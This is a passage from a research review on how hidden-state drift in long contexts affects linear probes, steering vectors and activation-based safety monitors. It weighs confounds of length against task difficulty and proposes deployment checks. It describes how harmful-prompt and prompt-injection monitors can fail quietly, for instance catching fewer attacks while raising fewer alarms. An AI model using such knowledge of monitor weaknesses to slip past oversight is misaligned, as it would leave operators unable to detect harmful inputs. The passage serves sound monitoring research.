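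Wrong answers have more than one internal cause. The probe could often recover the correct action when the model gave a different one, and a separate measurement showed that the output was no less sensitive to the relevant direction on those questions. But when a later instruction changed an entity's action, the probe did little better than guessing on the questions the model got wrong. In *When Context Changes*, by contrast, a probe on the final layer usually recovered the updated value. Whether a probe can recover the right answer when the model gives a wrong one therefore depends on the task, and perhaps on the model and layer.

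### Drift that levels off

Like classifier accuracy, Jensen–Shannon divergence can saturate, because its largest possible value with natural logarithms is ln 2, or 0.693. Wei and colleagues report that the divergence between attention patterns with and without the added text levels off at about 0.69. They interpret this as "attention locking", after which hallucinations become hard to correct, but the measure had levelled off because it had reached its maximum. In round 3 it is also identical to four decimal places for both Qwen models, at 0.6861 with relevant text and 0.6876 with unrelated text. It probably reflects the number of tokens much more than anything specific to the model.

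Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, instead argue that drift levels off over a conversation because something pulls the model back towards a stable level. They measured drift in outputs, not hidden states, by calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each turn between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on task. In one experiment, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user made increasingly incompatible requests. In another, they played customers with set goals in τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents.

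The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. To show that it returned to a stable level, Dongre and colleagues fitted

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise,

where Dₜ is the divergence at turn t. They interpret a negative b as a restoring force. But b would also be about −1 if every Dₜ were an independent random draw around the same average, with no force at all, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. The fitted slopes without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43, and each fit seems to use only seven changes between turns. The results are good evidence against rapid growth over eight turns, but not for a restoring force.

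One fit contradicts the theory. When the researchers reminded Llama-3.1-8B of the rules, the slope was −2.44. This implies that a divergence 1 unit above the stable level would be followed by one 1.44 units below it, then one 2.07 units above it, with the swings growing without limit. With so few turns, the slope is more likely to reflect noise than real instability.

In τ-Bench, reminders reduced average divergence by 6–12% in the three models and raised a language model's ratings of the replies by 16–27%. As with the rounds of added text, one intervention changed both quantities, so these results don't show that divergence would predict the rating of a particular reply. In the rewriting task, reminders slightly raised the estimated stable level for Llama-3.1-70B, from 14.8 to 15.7.

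A stable output divergence is weak evidence that hidden states are stable, because they could keep moving in directions that do not affect the next token. Accuracy could also keep falling after hidden states settle, for instance if each new turn depends on an earlier mistake.

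## Separating shift from length and task difficulty

Adding text to an input shifts the hidden states, and it can also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to that shift. A longer input usually contains more distracting material, may require more steps and often covers different topics. Shift and failure can therefore rise together even if neither affects the other, so a reliable correlation between drift and hallucination would still have several possible explanations.

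*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) mixes these causes. It tested Qwen2.5-7B on 500 questions from SQuAD, with texts of about 1,000 tokens, and 500 from NarrativeQA, with texts of about 95,000. The paper argues that texts at their natural length give stronger evidence about the effect of length than padded or shortened ones. However, nearly all the short inputs come from SQuAD, which asks about short encyclopedia passages, and nearly all the long ones come from NarrativeQA, which asks about whole books and film scripts. A difference in task scores could therefore come from the length, the genre or the questions, and a shift score would respond to all three as well.

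### The correlation at a fixed length

A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities go together once a third is held constant. If r_SF is the correlation between shift and failure, and r_SL and r_FL are their correlations with length, the correlation at a fixed length is

(r_SF − r_SL r_FL) / √[(1 − r_SL²)(1 − r_FL²)].

Suppose shift and failure have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with length. The partial correlation between shift and failure, controlling for length, is (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05, so the score would barely help predict failure among inputs of the same length.

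Small errors in these correlations can change the partial correlation substantially. If both correlations with length were 0.85 instead of 0.9, it would be 0.28 rather than −0.05. If the data consisted of six length bins, the 95% confidence interval around −0.05 would run from about −0.89 to 0.87.

Controlling for length also requires measuring it on the right scale. Suppose inputs range from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens in steps that double the length, and each doubling raises shift by one fixed amount and failure by another. Shift and failure then each have a correlation of 0.85 with the raw token count, and the partial correlation between them, controlling for that count, is 1, even though length fully determines both. Using the logarithm of the token count would solve the problem here, but comparing inputs of equal length avoids having to guess the scale.

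Shift can cause failures even if its partial correlation with them, controlling for length, is near zero. Length might cause failures by moving the hidden states, which would make shift a mediator between length and failure. Suppose the true shift depends only on length and causes the failures, but the score measures it with some noise. If the score and the failures each have a correlation of 0.9 with length, their correlation with each other is 0.81 and their partial correlation is 0. Controlling for length hides the effect of shift because inputs of the same length have the same true shift.

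If token count predicts failure at least as well as the shift score, forecasting failure doesn't require knowing whether length causes it through shift or shift is only a by-product of length. The distinction matters for repairing the probe or the model, because reversing the shift would help only if the shift was causing the failure.

Even if length affects failure only through shift, measuring shift can improve a forecast based on length, as long as shift varies among inputs of the same length. If, in that case, the correlation is 0.9 between length and shift and 0.8 between shift and failure, then the correlation between length and failure is 0.72, and the partial correlation between shift and failure, controlling for length, is 0.50. A useful experiment therefore needs inputs of equal length whose hidden states have shifted by different amounts.

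### Lengthening the input without changing the problem

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) split short tasks into the evidence needed to solve them and the question, then inserted essays between the two. The tasks were school mathematics, general knowledge, programming and a simple test in which the model adds three of 50 listed numbers. In separate runs, the researchers asked the models to recite the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of added text, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. The paper reports losses of 13.9% to 85% across its experiments.

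A model that can recite the evidence on request may still use it poorly while solving the problem, and the essays may distract it. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the essays with blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost 48 percentage points on the addition test and Mistral-7B lost 30 on mathematics. They then put the spaces before the evidence, which kept the evidence and question together, and Llama lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

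In the strictest control, filler sat between the evidence and the question but was masked so that the models could not attend to it, which meant it affected only the distance between the two. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change, in percentage points, with 7,500 and 30,000 tokens of masked filler.

| Task | Llama: no filler | 7,500 | 30,000 | Mistral: no filler | 7,500 | 30,000 |
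|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 97.0% | −35.0 | −50.0 | 66.0% | −11.0 | −34.0 |
| Mathematics | 86.1% | −3.3 | −19.6 | 64.5% | −4.8 | −15.1 |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | −15.9 | −21.1 | 53.8% | −7.5 | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3% | −22.0 | −50.0 | 34.8% | −8.5 | −7.9 |

These layouts change the hidden states in different ways. With masked filler in the middle, the evidence comes first, so its hidden states are the same as in a short prompt. Only the hidden states of the question and answer can shift, and only because the evidence is further away. With spaces before the evidence, that distance stays the same, so the shift must come mainly from attention to the spaces. Accuracy fell in both layouts. Measuring the shift in each would show whether the same score predicts the loss in both, but Du and colleagues report only accuracy and recitation.

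On their addition test with masked filler, Llama lost 35 points at 7,500 tokens, 24 at 15,000 and 50 at 30,000, so its losses did not rise steadily with token count. A shift score that followed this pattern would predict the losses better than token count does. However, the whole-number scores suggest that the test had only about 100 problems, so the smaller loss at 15,000 tokens could be due to chance.

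The losses also vary between models. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition test and at most 8.5 points on mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 scored 6 to 9 points higher on mathematics than it had without filler. The experiments are good evidence that length can reduce accuracy when the problem stays the same, but all of these models are well behind the current generation, so the measured losses are probably a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

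### What the padding adds

Filler text can affect a model in ways unrelated to the text's length. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) initially reported that a model's behaviour drifted as its context grew from about 4,000 to 259,000 tokens. The revised version attributes the drift to the repetitive padding text and warns against treating it as a general effect of length.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) guarded against this problem by using eight padding conditions. To study why models do worse with 100 answer options than with four, it lengthened the prompts to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens without changing the question or the options. Scores for the Gemini models and A.X-4.0 varied by less than 0.14 across the padding conditions, so the paper attributes most of the decline to confusion among similar options. Some other models did much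 worse when the padding was English text. If the researchers had used only English padding, they could have mistaken an effect of its content for an effect of length.

Average accuracy can also hide what padding does to individual answers. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added between 10 and 10,000 tokens of made-up words to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. More filler generally had a larger effect on individual questions, but it also changed which questions were affected. A score that identifies the vulnerable questions at 100 tokens may miss those that fail at 10,000, so a study that forecasts failure on individual inputs has to test each length separately.

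How much a long input lowers accuracy depends on the difficulty of the problem. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each, with and without a long input, and found that accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones. Subtracting one average penalty for difficulty would therefore not remove the confound. An analyst would have to compare short and long versions of the same problem, or at least of problems that were equally difficult before the input was lengthened.

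The same study found that longer inputs made models reason less. For Qwen3.5-27B, a few hundred tokens of distracting text could shorten the reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts shortened it by 50%. Shorter reasoning could partly explain why longer inputs lower accuracy. Reasoning length is easy to measure without hidden states, but only after the model has answered, whereas a shift score can be computed from the prompt beforehand.

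### Longer inputs that contain more work

In many long-context tests, the problem grows with the input. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared three abilities in 30 models. Recall means finding a fact in the text. State tracking means working out a result after many changes, such as where a ball is after a series of cup swaps. Pattern learning means predicting a new case from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from past games.

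Recall stayed fairly constant between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while state tracking declined steadily. But longer state-tracking inputs contain more changes, and missing one can make the answer wrong, so accuracy can fall sharply even if the model is just as reliable at each step. A model that processed each change correctly 99.9% of the time and never recovered from a mistake would be right about 90% of the time after 100 changes and 37% after 1,000.

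Pattern learning is more informative because additional examples should make it easier. Some models improved at moderate lengths, but performance generally declined at longer ones, which is hard to explain by task difficulty. Some models that reason before answering used up their token allowance without giving an answer, which is another possible explanation for their decline. Raising the allowance from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 helped little more. An unfinished answer counts as a failure, but it may have little to do with how far the prompt's hidden states have shifted.

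In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) tried to vary length and difficulty separately. In their test, Long-Transduction, a model reads a long list of records and rewrites each one, for example by solving a sum or sorting a few identifiers. On average over seven models, accuracy fell by 62.8% as the combined length of input and output grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Changing the format of the records reduced accuracy by 36.5%, and making each record more complex reduced it by 39.9%.

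Length and difficulty are more separate in these tasks than in state tracking, but not completely. The score is the share of records that the model gets exactly right, so a longer list does not automatically lower it. A longer list still makes it harder for the model to keep its place and requires far more output, about 61,000 tokens on average at the longest setting. In one of the table tasks, the number of definitions that the model has to look up also increases with length, from two adjectives and two nouns at the easiest setting to 16 of each.

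Accuracy at a given length also depends heavily on the task. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 96.1% on arithmetic and 26.2% on transforming tables. Arithmetic and tables probably produce different hidden states at any length, so a shift score could separate the two tasks without measuring anything about failure. Comparing short and long versions of the same task would avoid this problem.

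The distance to relevant earlier text can affect performance separately from total length. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested whether models could recognise repeated records, process the current record and keep a running count over hundreds of steps. Recognition errors rose because the models missed repeats whose originals lay far back and mistook new records for repeats. When the distance to the original stayed constant, performance did not get worse. A forecast based only on total length would miss this difference.

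Agents raise a further problem because they partly determine the length of their own prompts. In *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed one to eight connected features from web applications and asked nine models to restore them. As the number of removed features rose from one to eight, the median prompt at each step grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens and the success rate fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. The researchers then grouped the runs by average prompt size, with the success rates shown below.

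| Average prompt size (tokens) | 1 feature | 2 features | 4 features | 6 features | 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 | 82.6% | 77.1% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 24.2% |
| 80,000–120,000 | 77.0% | 58.9% | 39.5% | 30.1% | 22.5% |
| 120,000–200,000 | 54.5% | 68.8% | 33.3% | 25.4% | 23.1% |

Success falls substantially in every row, so longer prompts cannot explain all of the decline. The correlation between prompt size and success was between −0.20 and −0.05 among tasks with the same number of features, and +0.11 when Kim and colleagues compared only runs of the same task.

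The positive figure does not show that long prompts are harmless, because runs of the same task differ mainly in which model attempted it. The most successful model, GPT-6 Astra, also spent the most steps inspecting the applications, which probably lengthened its prompts. An agent that gets stuck may also keep working and accumulate text, which would bias the figure in the other direction. Adding filler to randomly chosen runs would better test the effect of length.

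*InteractiveWorld* (2026) measures task length by the number of actions in a reference solution, so the agents' own choices do not affect it. Length is scaled from 0 for the shortest task in a family of similar tasks to 1 for the longest. Across 120 tasks and eight models, longer tasks had lower success rates. But a longer solution also involves more work, and the paper says that the association does not prove that length causes failure.

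### Length-only baselines and attainable scores

A forecast from hidden states should be compared with one that uses only the length of the input. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for linear probes that predict, before a model starts writing, whether it will solve a problem. The probes had a higher AUROC than question length in 14 of 15 comparisons on mathematics and programming. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B with greedy decoding, where length alone had an AUROC of 0.73 and the probe had 0.68.

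The researchers also tried a classifier based on the words in the question. On programming problems, it scored 0.86 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, close to the probe's 0.91, and 0.83 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, slightly above the probe's 0.81. A length baseline is therefore the minimum, and a word-based baseline is also necessary if topics differ between short and long inputs.

Ordinary mathematics questions do not differ much in length. Length would probably be a stronger baseline for predicting failure in a set of inputs from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained their probes on labelled successes and failures, which gives the probes a large advantage over a shift score that uses no labels.

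A probe's score can also fall because the new inputs contain less information about the concept. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6*, proposes measuring a probe against two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple set of features can reach, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The share of the available range that the probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

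Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, a model has to infer how much their true effects differ. In the shifted data, sampling error was larger relative to these differences, which made them harder to infer. The table gives R² for a probe that predicts the studies' total weight.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
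|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of range recovered | 78% | 82% |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but the probe still recovered about the same share of what was available, so someone who saw only the raw scores might have wrongly blamed the hidden states. The model's own estimates did get worse relative to what was possible. On the original data, their error was within 3% of the error of an ideal method that knew how much the true effects differed, but on the shifted data it was more than twice the ideal method's error.

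For long documents, length and word counts could provide the floor. Garg found that a classifier based on short sequences of words or characters identified attributes such as a user's age or education from conversations with 92–98% accuracy. Published probes for the same attributes scored 94–98%, so their high scores are not evidence that the hidden states contained anything beyond the wording. The ceiling is harder to estimate, and setting it too low makes the probe look better than it is. A refit probe's score cannot serve as the ceiling because it measures only what is linearly readable.

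If padding a labelled example with filler does not change the correct label, an ideal reader could classify the padded version as well as the original, because the original text is still there. Any fall in the probe's score is then a failure to recover available information.

### A decisive test

The strongest test would take short examples with known labels and pad each one to several lengths, such as 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. Each length would need several kinds of non-repetitive filler, so that the hidden states move by different amounts while the token count stays the same. Most of the filler should come before the example, because later text cannot change the example's hidden states. Versions with the filler after the example would be a useful check, since those hidden states should not shift.

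| Part of the test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Same example at every length | Is the problem itself getting harder? |
| Several fillers at each length | Does shift matter when length is constant? |
| Frozen and refit probes | Is the concept still linearly readable? |
| Steered, unsteered and control-vector runs | Has the vector lost its effect, or has the model got worse anyway? |
| Forecast from token count alone | Does the shift score add anything? |
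| Held-out models and concepts | Does the forecast work on new cases? |

For the probes, the analyst would record scores on the example's own tokens as well as the pooled score for the whole input. If only the pooled score gets worse, the cause is pooling, not a shift in the example's hidden states. Refitting the probe on the example's tokens would also avoid most of the storage demands that Kramár and colleagues faced when they trained probes on entire long prompts.

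*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared frozen and refit probes at successive stages of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refit at each stage fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss, but according to the paper, this does not show how much of the change was a rotation of the hidden states and how much was lost information. The frozen probe's score also fell at every stage, so the number of training steps would have ranked its scores perfectly, and token count could do the same in a test of length.

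*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) made part of the steering comparison. Models had to retrieve facts hidden in long texts while a steering vector pushed them to put their answers in quotation marks. Ordinary steering vectors worked up to 2,000 tokens, but at 16,000 one method, DISCO-Q, produced the right format less than half as often. The paper's own method, which alters the vectors to disturb attention less, weakened less. This is direct evidence that steering can weaken with length when the required behaviour stays the same.

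A fuller version would measure the effect in log-odds and add two control vectors: a random one, as in *VERS*, and one for an unrelated concept. It should also separately compare task accuracy between steered and unsteered runs at every length.

The analyst would then fit the forecasting rule with and without the shift score, treating each token count as a separate category to avoid assuming any shape for its effect. The score passes if adding it reduces the error on models and concepts left out of the fitting. *Legible Failures* is only a partial precedent. It tested frozen probes on new inputs but fitted a separate probe for each model, so its results do not show that a forecasting rule would transfer from one model to another.

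Such a test needs many concepts and models, not only many prompts. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02, so small drops would be mostly noise. Padded versions of the same example are also not independent. *InteractiveWorld* dealt with a similar problem by keeping all eight models' results on a task together when it estimated uncertainty. Here the analyst should resample whole concepts and whole models.

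An intervention could then test whether the shift is harmful or only a by-product of length. For a probe, the analyst could subtract the average displacement of the long inputs from their hidden states and apply the frozen probe again. If this restored the false-positive rate, the displacement caused the change. The subtraction would not restore the ranking of the long inputs, because it changes all their scores by the same amount. To test the effect on the model's own answers, the analyst would have to edit the hidden states while the model runs and check whether accuracy recovers.

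Searches of recent preprints found no study that runs this whole test. The closest is *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), which examines how prompts optimised for a task change a model's hidden states. Its control was unoptimised padding of the same length. The padding alone shifted the hidden states, made probes transfer less well and lowered task performance.

All three effects therefore occurred together even though the problem was no harder. But the optimised prompts also moved the hidden states, and the researchers conclude that distance from the original prompt does not correspond to how well a model has adapted to the task. The shift had a similar structure in both cases. In early layers, most of it was a displacement common to all inputs, and in later layers the remainder was spread over many directions. The researchers had to intervene in the model's computation to find out which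 changes mattered. Their control shows that added text can cause both shift and failure, but it does not show whether inputs with more shift fail more often than others of the same length.

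## Which measures to monitor in deployment

Without such a test, operators have to rely on evidence from other kinds of shift. The closest direct comparison is by Shire and Kim, who studied a change of model rather than longer inputs. Their results apply to long context only if longer inputs affect probe scores in a similar way to a new model.

### Checks compared after a model update

Shire and Kim make 18 main comparisons, each covering one model update and one dataset at the layer where the probe had worked best. They count an update as damaging if the false-positive rate at least doubles or falls to half or less, which happened in 11 comparisons. The rate rose in ten of these, at worst from about 1% to 15.12%, while AUROC hardly changed.

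The eleventh is more worrying for a safety monitor. When version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct replaced version 0.1, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Operators tend to notice extra false alarms because someone has to review them, but they could easily mistake a drop in alarms for an improvement.

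The researchers compared ways of detecting the damage on 156 cases, using probes at many layers. About 103 of the cases were damaged, though the number varied slightly with how they split the benign prompts. The table shows how well each check detected the damage.

| Check | Data needed | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | Labelled prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
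| Rate estimated from mean and spread of scores | Benign prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of flagged prompts | Benign prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on scores | Benign prompts | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC check uses criteria from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). It raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. It flagged only two of the 156 cases because the updates had hardly affected the ranking. AUROC is still worth monitoring. In Duan's experiments, fine-tuning a model reduced a frozen probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. Long context could damage the ranking, the operating point or both, so an operator needs a check for each.

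Estimating the rate worked about as well as counting it directly. The direct count was also sometimes wrong, because it was taken on one set of benign prompts and checked against another. Most of the estimate's errors therefore probably come from sampling noise in cases close to the factor-of-two limit, rather than from the normal approximation.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would look even worse in a deployment where damage is rare. If one length bin in ten were damaged and the checks performed as they did here, only about a fifth of the test's alarms would be correct, compared with half of the alarms from the estimated rate. These figures may be imprecise because the 156 cases come from only nine combinations of update and dataset, and neighbouring layers of one model are likely to fail together.

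The researchers also tried Average Thresholded Confidence, Garg and colleagues' method for forecasting accuracy. It flagged only 47.9% of the damaged cases, but it ranked cases by damage slightly better than the estimated rate did (AUROC 0.965 versus 0.952). The main problem may therefore be its usual alarm level, and a different level might work better.

CKA was a poor predictor of increases in the false-positive rate. For the update that raised the rate to 15.12%, the lowest CKA at any layer was 0.918. For the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest was 0.993, which most people would read as almost no change, yet the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

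The damage also depends on the threshold. With thresholds set for 5% false positives instead of 1%, only six of the 18 comparisons showed damage. Operators should therefore run any such check at the threshold they use.

### Benign scores in each length bin

The estimated rate is easy to adapt to long inputs. An operator would calculate the ratio G, defined earlier, for each length bin L, using the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores in that bin. The operator would then investigate any bin where this ratio, G_L, is at least 2 or at most 0.5. This adaptation is a proposal, since Shire and Kim did not vary input length. The factor-of-two limits are their convention, and a hospital or bank with few reviewers might want an alarm well before its false positives double.

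The benign inputs can come from stored benign prompts padded with benign filler or from a random sample of real long inputs. The padded prompts keep their labels. The real inputs take more work because they have to be reviewed, but they include the subjects and formats that users send. If G_L is high for the real inputs and close to 1 for the padded ones, the cause is more likely to be the content of the real inputs than their length.

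The scores have to come from the same pooling rule that the deployed probe uses, or the check will miss pooling failures. Max pooling also violates the formula's assumption of normally distributed scores, because it takes the highest of many token scores. The Gumbel distribution, a common approximation for such maxima, has a longer upper tail. Suppose benign scores follow it, the threshold gives 1% false positives, and long context raises every score by half a standard deviation. The true false-positive rate rises by a factor of 1.9, but the formula gives 4.9. Counting the flagged inputs directly is therefore safer for max-pooled probes.

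The larger limitation is that scores on benign inputs contain no information about scores on harmful ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that detectors with thresholds fixed on benign prompts missed from 1% to 97% of attacks, depending on the attack type. If long context lowers the scores of harmful inputs but not benign ones, G_L stays at 1 while the probe stops working.

### Labelled items in long contexts

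To measure detection, an operator needs inputs known to be harmful, which the padded examples from the test described earlier can supply. Running the deployed probe on these examples gives its AUROC, false-positive rate and true-positive rate at each length. It also detects a reversed ranking, as long as the examples are on the same topic as the surrounding text.

AUROC alone is not enough to monitor a probe in deployment. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but with its threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. This is partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold applies to the highest score in up to ten attempts at the same task,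 which raises the threshold.

Labelled items can also show whether moving the threshold would help. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a frozen detector, which uses a model's attention weights to flag harmful prompts, on paraphrased prompts. AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.858, and F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, fell from 0.925 to 0.734.

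Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings. But F1 and AUROC use different scales, so the larger fall in F1 is weak evidence for that. When they chose a new threshold using labelled paraphrases, F1 rose only to 0.769, which suggests that most of the loss came from the poorer ranking. On a separate collection of jailbreak prompts, a new threshold helped more, raising F1 from 0.559 to 0.664. An operator with only unlabelled inputs could not have told these two cases apart.

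The main drawback of this test is the compute it needs. Running 1,000 examples at 100,000 tokens each means processing 100 million tokens for a single length bin, compared with about 100,000 for the same examples without filler. It therefore makes sense to run the test when a probe is first deployed and after any change to the model or the typical input, and to rely on benign scores from ordinary traffic in between. The results may also be too optimistic if harmful content is harder to detect in natural long documents than in filler.

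### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed but the ranking is intact, the operator can choose a new threshold. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored benign prompts scored by the updated model. Across nine comparisons, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. For long inputs, the operator can similarly set a separate threshold for each length bin, a method Janga and Zhan tested on detectors of AI-generated text.

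Resetting the threshold does not necessarily restore detection. After the update that had raised the false-positive rate to 15.12%, the probe with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. Detection would fall much further if harmful and benign scores followed the same distribution (an AUROC of 0.5). A threshold that flags 1% of benign inputs would then flag only 1% of harmful ones, and an operator monitoring only the false-positive rate would miss the failure.

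Using unlabelled traffic instead of benign prompts to reset the threshold is risky at long context, because long inputs may well contain a different share of harmful requests from short ones. With this method, the operator chooses the new threshold so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before. Shire and Kim found that this works if the share of harmful prompts stays at 1%. When that share rose to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to 12–31% of its target on one of their datasets, and the probe caught only 20.5–22.9% of harmful prompts.

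An operator who uses several thresholds, for example one to log an input and another to block it, can recalibrate the whole range of scores. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method that makes each score correspond to a fixed false-positive rate. On one held-out dataset, the relative error in that rate was at most 2.3% for targets from 10% down to 0.1%, and at most 7.2% for a target of 0.01%. Fitting a separate calibration for each length bin would keep the false-positive rate at each threshold the same as inputs get longer.

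*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* uses risk control, which sets a threshold that keeps a chosen kind of error below a limit. The operator can limit either false alarms or missed detections, but not both with a single threshold, because lowering one raises the other. Shire and Kim note that the calibration examples have to come from the same distribution as the inputs in deployment. A limit calibrated on short prompts therefore isn't guaranteed to hold for long ones.

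Another possible repair is to leave the probe unchanged and transform the new hidden states to resemble the old ones. Duan fitted such a map by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, and in one experiment it repaired all 111 damaged probes, as measured by AUROC. At long context, an operator could fit the map to pairs of hidden states from each example with and without filler. However, Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, and the false-positive rate was still too high or too low by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one kind and in 13 with the other. The operator therefore has to check the threshold after realignment.

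### Whole-space distance as a prompt to investigate

Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several datasets and measured how far the average benign hidden state moved, in units of each coordinate's standard deviation. Their results allow a rough comparison between this total distance and the movement along the probe's direction. The table covers Alpaca (general instructions) and PKU-SafeRLHF (safety examples), the two datasets whose training text did not overlap with the test prompts. The third column is each distance multiplied by the cosine between the shift and the probe's direction.

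| Fine-tuning | Total distance moved | Movement along the probe's direction | Change in share of harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 25 steps | 28.9 | −0.04 | +3.9 points |
| Alpaca, 100 steps | 17.5 | −0.02 | +3.4 points |
| Alpaca, 400 steps | 16.1 | −0.05 | +2.9 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 25 steps | 51.2 | 2.09 | +27.4 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 100 steps | 22.3 | 0.78 | +10.5 points |
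| PKU-SafeRLHF, 400 steps | 25.1 | 1.16 | +19.0 points |

In these runs, total distance partly tracks the change in the probe's decisions. The run with the largest movement had the largest change, and the two runs with the smallest movements had the two smallest changes. But activations moved further in the first Alpaca run than in two of the safety runs, and far fewer of the probe's decisions changed. An alarm set at a distance of 20 would have flagged that run along with all three safety runs. Movement along the probe's direction, by contrast, separates the two datasets completely. These results come from six runs of one model, so they can only illustrate the problem.

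*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a sharper mismatch between shift and loss of accuracy in models that make predictions from tables of data. Its shift measure was 0.352 on a hospital readmission dataset, where accuracy did not fall, and 0.069 on a dataset of tissue images, where accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points. A test based on this measure responded to both harmless and harmful shifts. The paper recommends reporting it with a second measure that indicates whether the shift does harm.

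Whole-space distance is still useful for deciding which length bins to test first. It requires no labels and no particular probe, so one calculation can cover every probe and steering vector that uses the same layer. If a length bin is much further from the reference set than it was last month, something about the inputs or the model has changed, and the operator can start labelled tests with that bin. Operators should still run all planned tests when the distance is small, because a shift that is small overall can be large along a probe's direction.

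Duan predicted how much a probe's AUROC would change before anyone ran the updated model, using features such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original performance and the geometry of the original hidden states. For updates absent from the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.63 for the best table of past averages. For an unfamiliar model, the advantage was much smaller (0.67 versus 0.64).

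Most of the forecast's success comes from simple information like the table of averages, which plays the same role here as token count does at long context. In a separate comparison, adding the geometry of the hidden states raised the correlation by 0.022. Duan recommends using the forecast to choose which probes to re-test first, but warns against using it in place of a test.

### Letting the distance change the output

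An operator could also use the distance automatically, so that the probe has less influence on unfamiliar inputs. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, do this for general prediction models by mixing the model's prediction p_f with a fallback p₀ that the user chooses:

p(y|x) = τ(x) p_f(y|x) + [1 − τ(x)] p₀(y|x).

The weight τ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input's Mahalanobis distance from the training data. A small neural network learns this relationship from validation examples that resemble the training data, and its design prevents τ from increasing with distance. As the distance grows without limit, the output approaches the fallback. For classification, the method mixes the scores before converting them to probabilities.

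Ziomek and colleagues report that predictions were worse at larger distances across their tasks, which include images, text and tables. The method depends on that relationship, which may not hold for probes on long inputs. Averaging over more tokens can reduce the spread of hidden states so much that long inputs lie closer to the reference mean than typical short ones. The weight τ would then be higher for long inputs, even if the probe had failed on them.

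Long inputs can also lie far beyond every validation example, so the shape of the small network, rather than data, determines how much weight the probe gets. If the weight drops to zero for all long inputs and the fallback is a constant, such as the usual share of harmful requests, every long input gets the same score and the AUROC on them is 0.5. This avoids confident wrong answers but does not detect anything. The combination of an uncertainty probe with answer probabilities, described earlier, had much the same problem.

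A better fallback would be another detector that works at long context, such as a language model prompted to classify the input. Fitting τ on labelled examples placed in long contexts would also show whether the distance tracks errors there. But with those examples, the operator can measure how well the probe does at each length and switch to the other detector at lengths where that detector does better.

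### Checking steering directly

For steering vectors, the operator can repeat the earlier comparison, with and without the vector, on a sample of inputs at each context length. This detects a weakened or reversed effect, whatever the cause.

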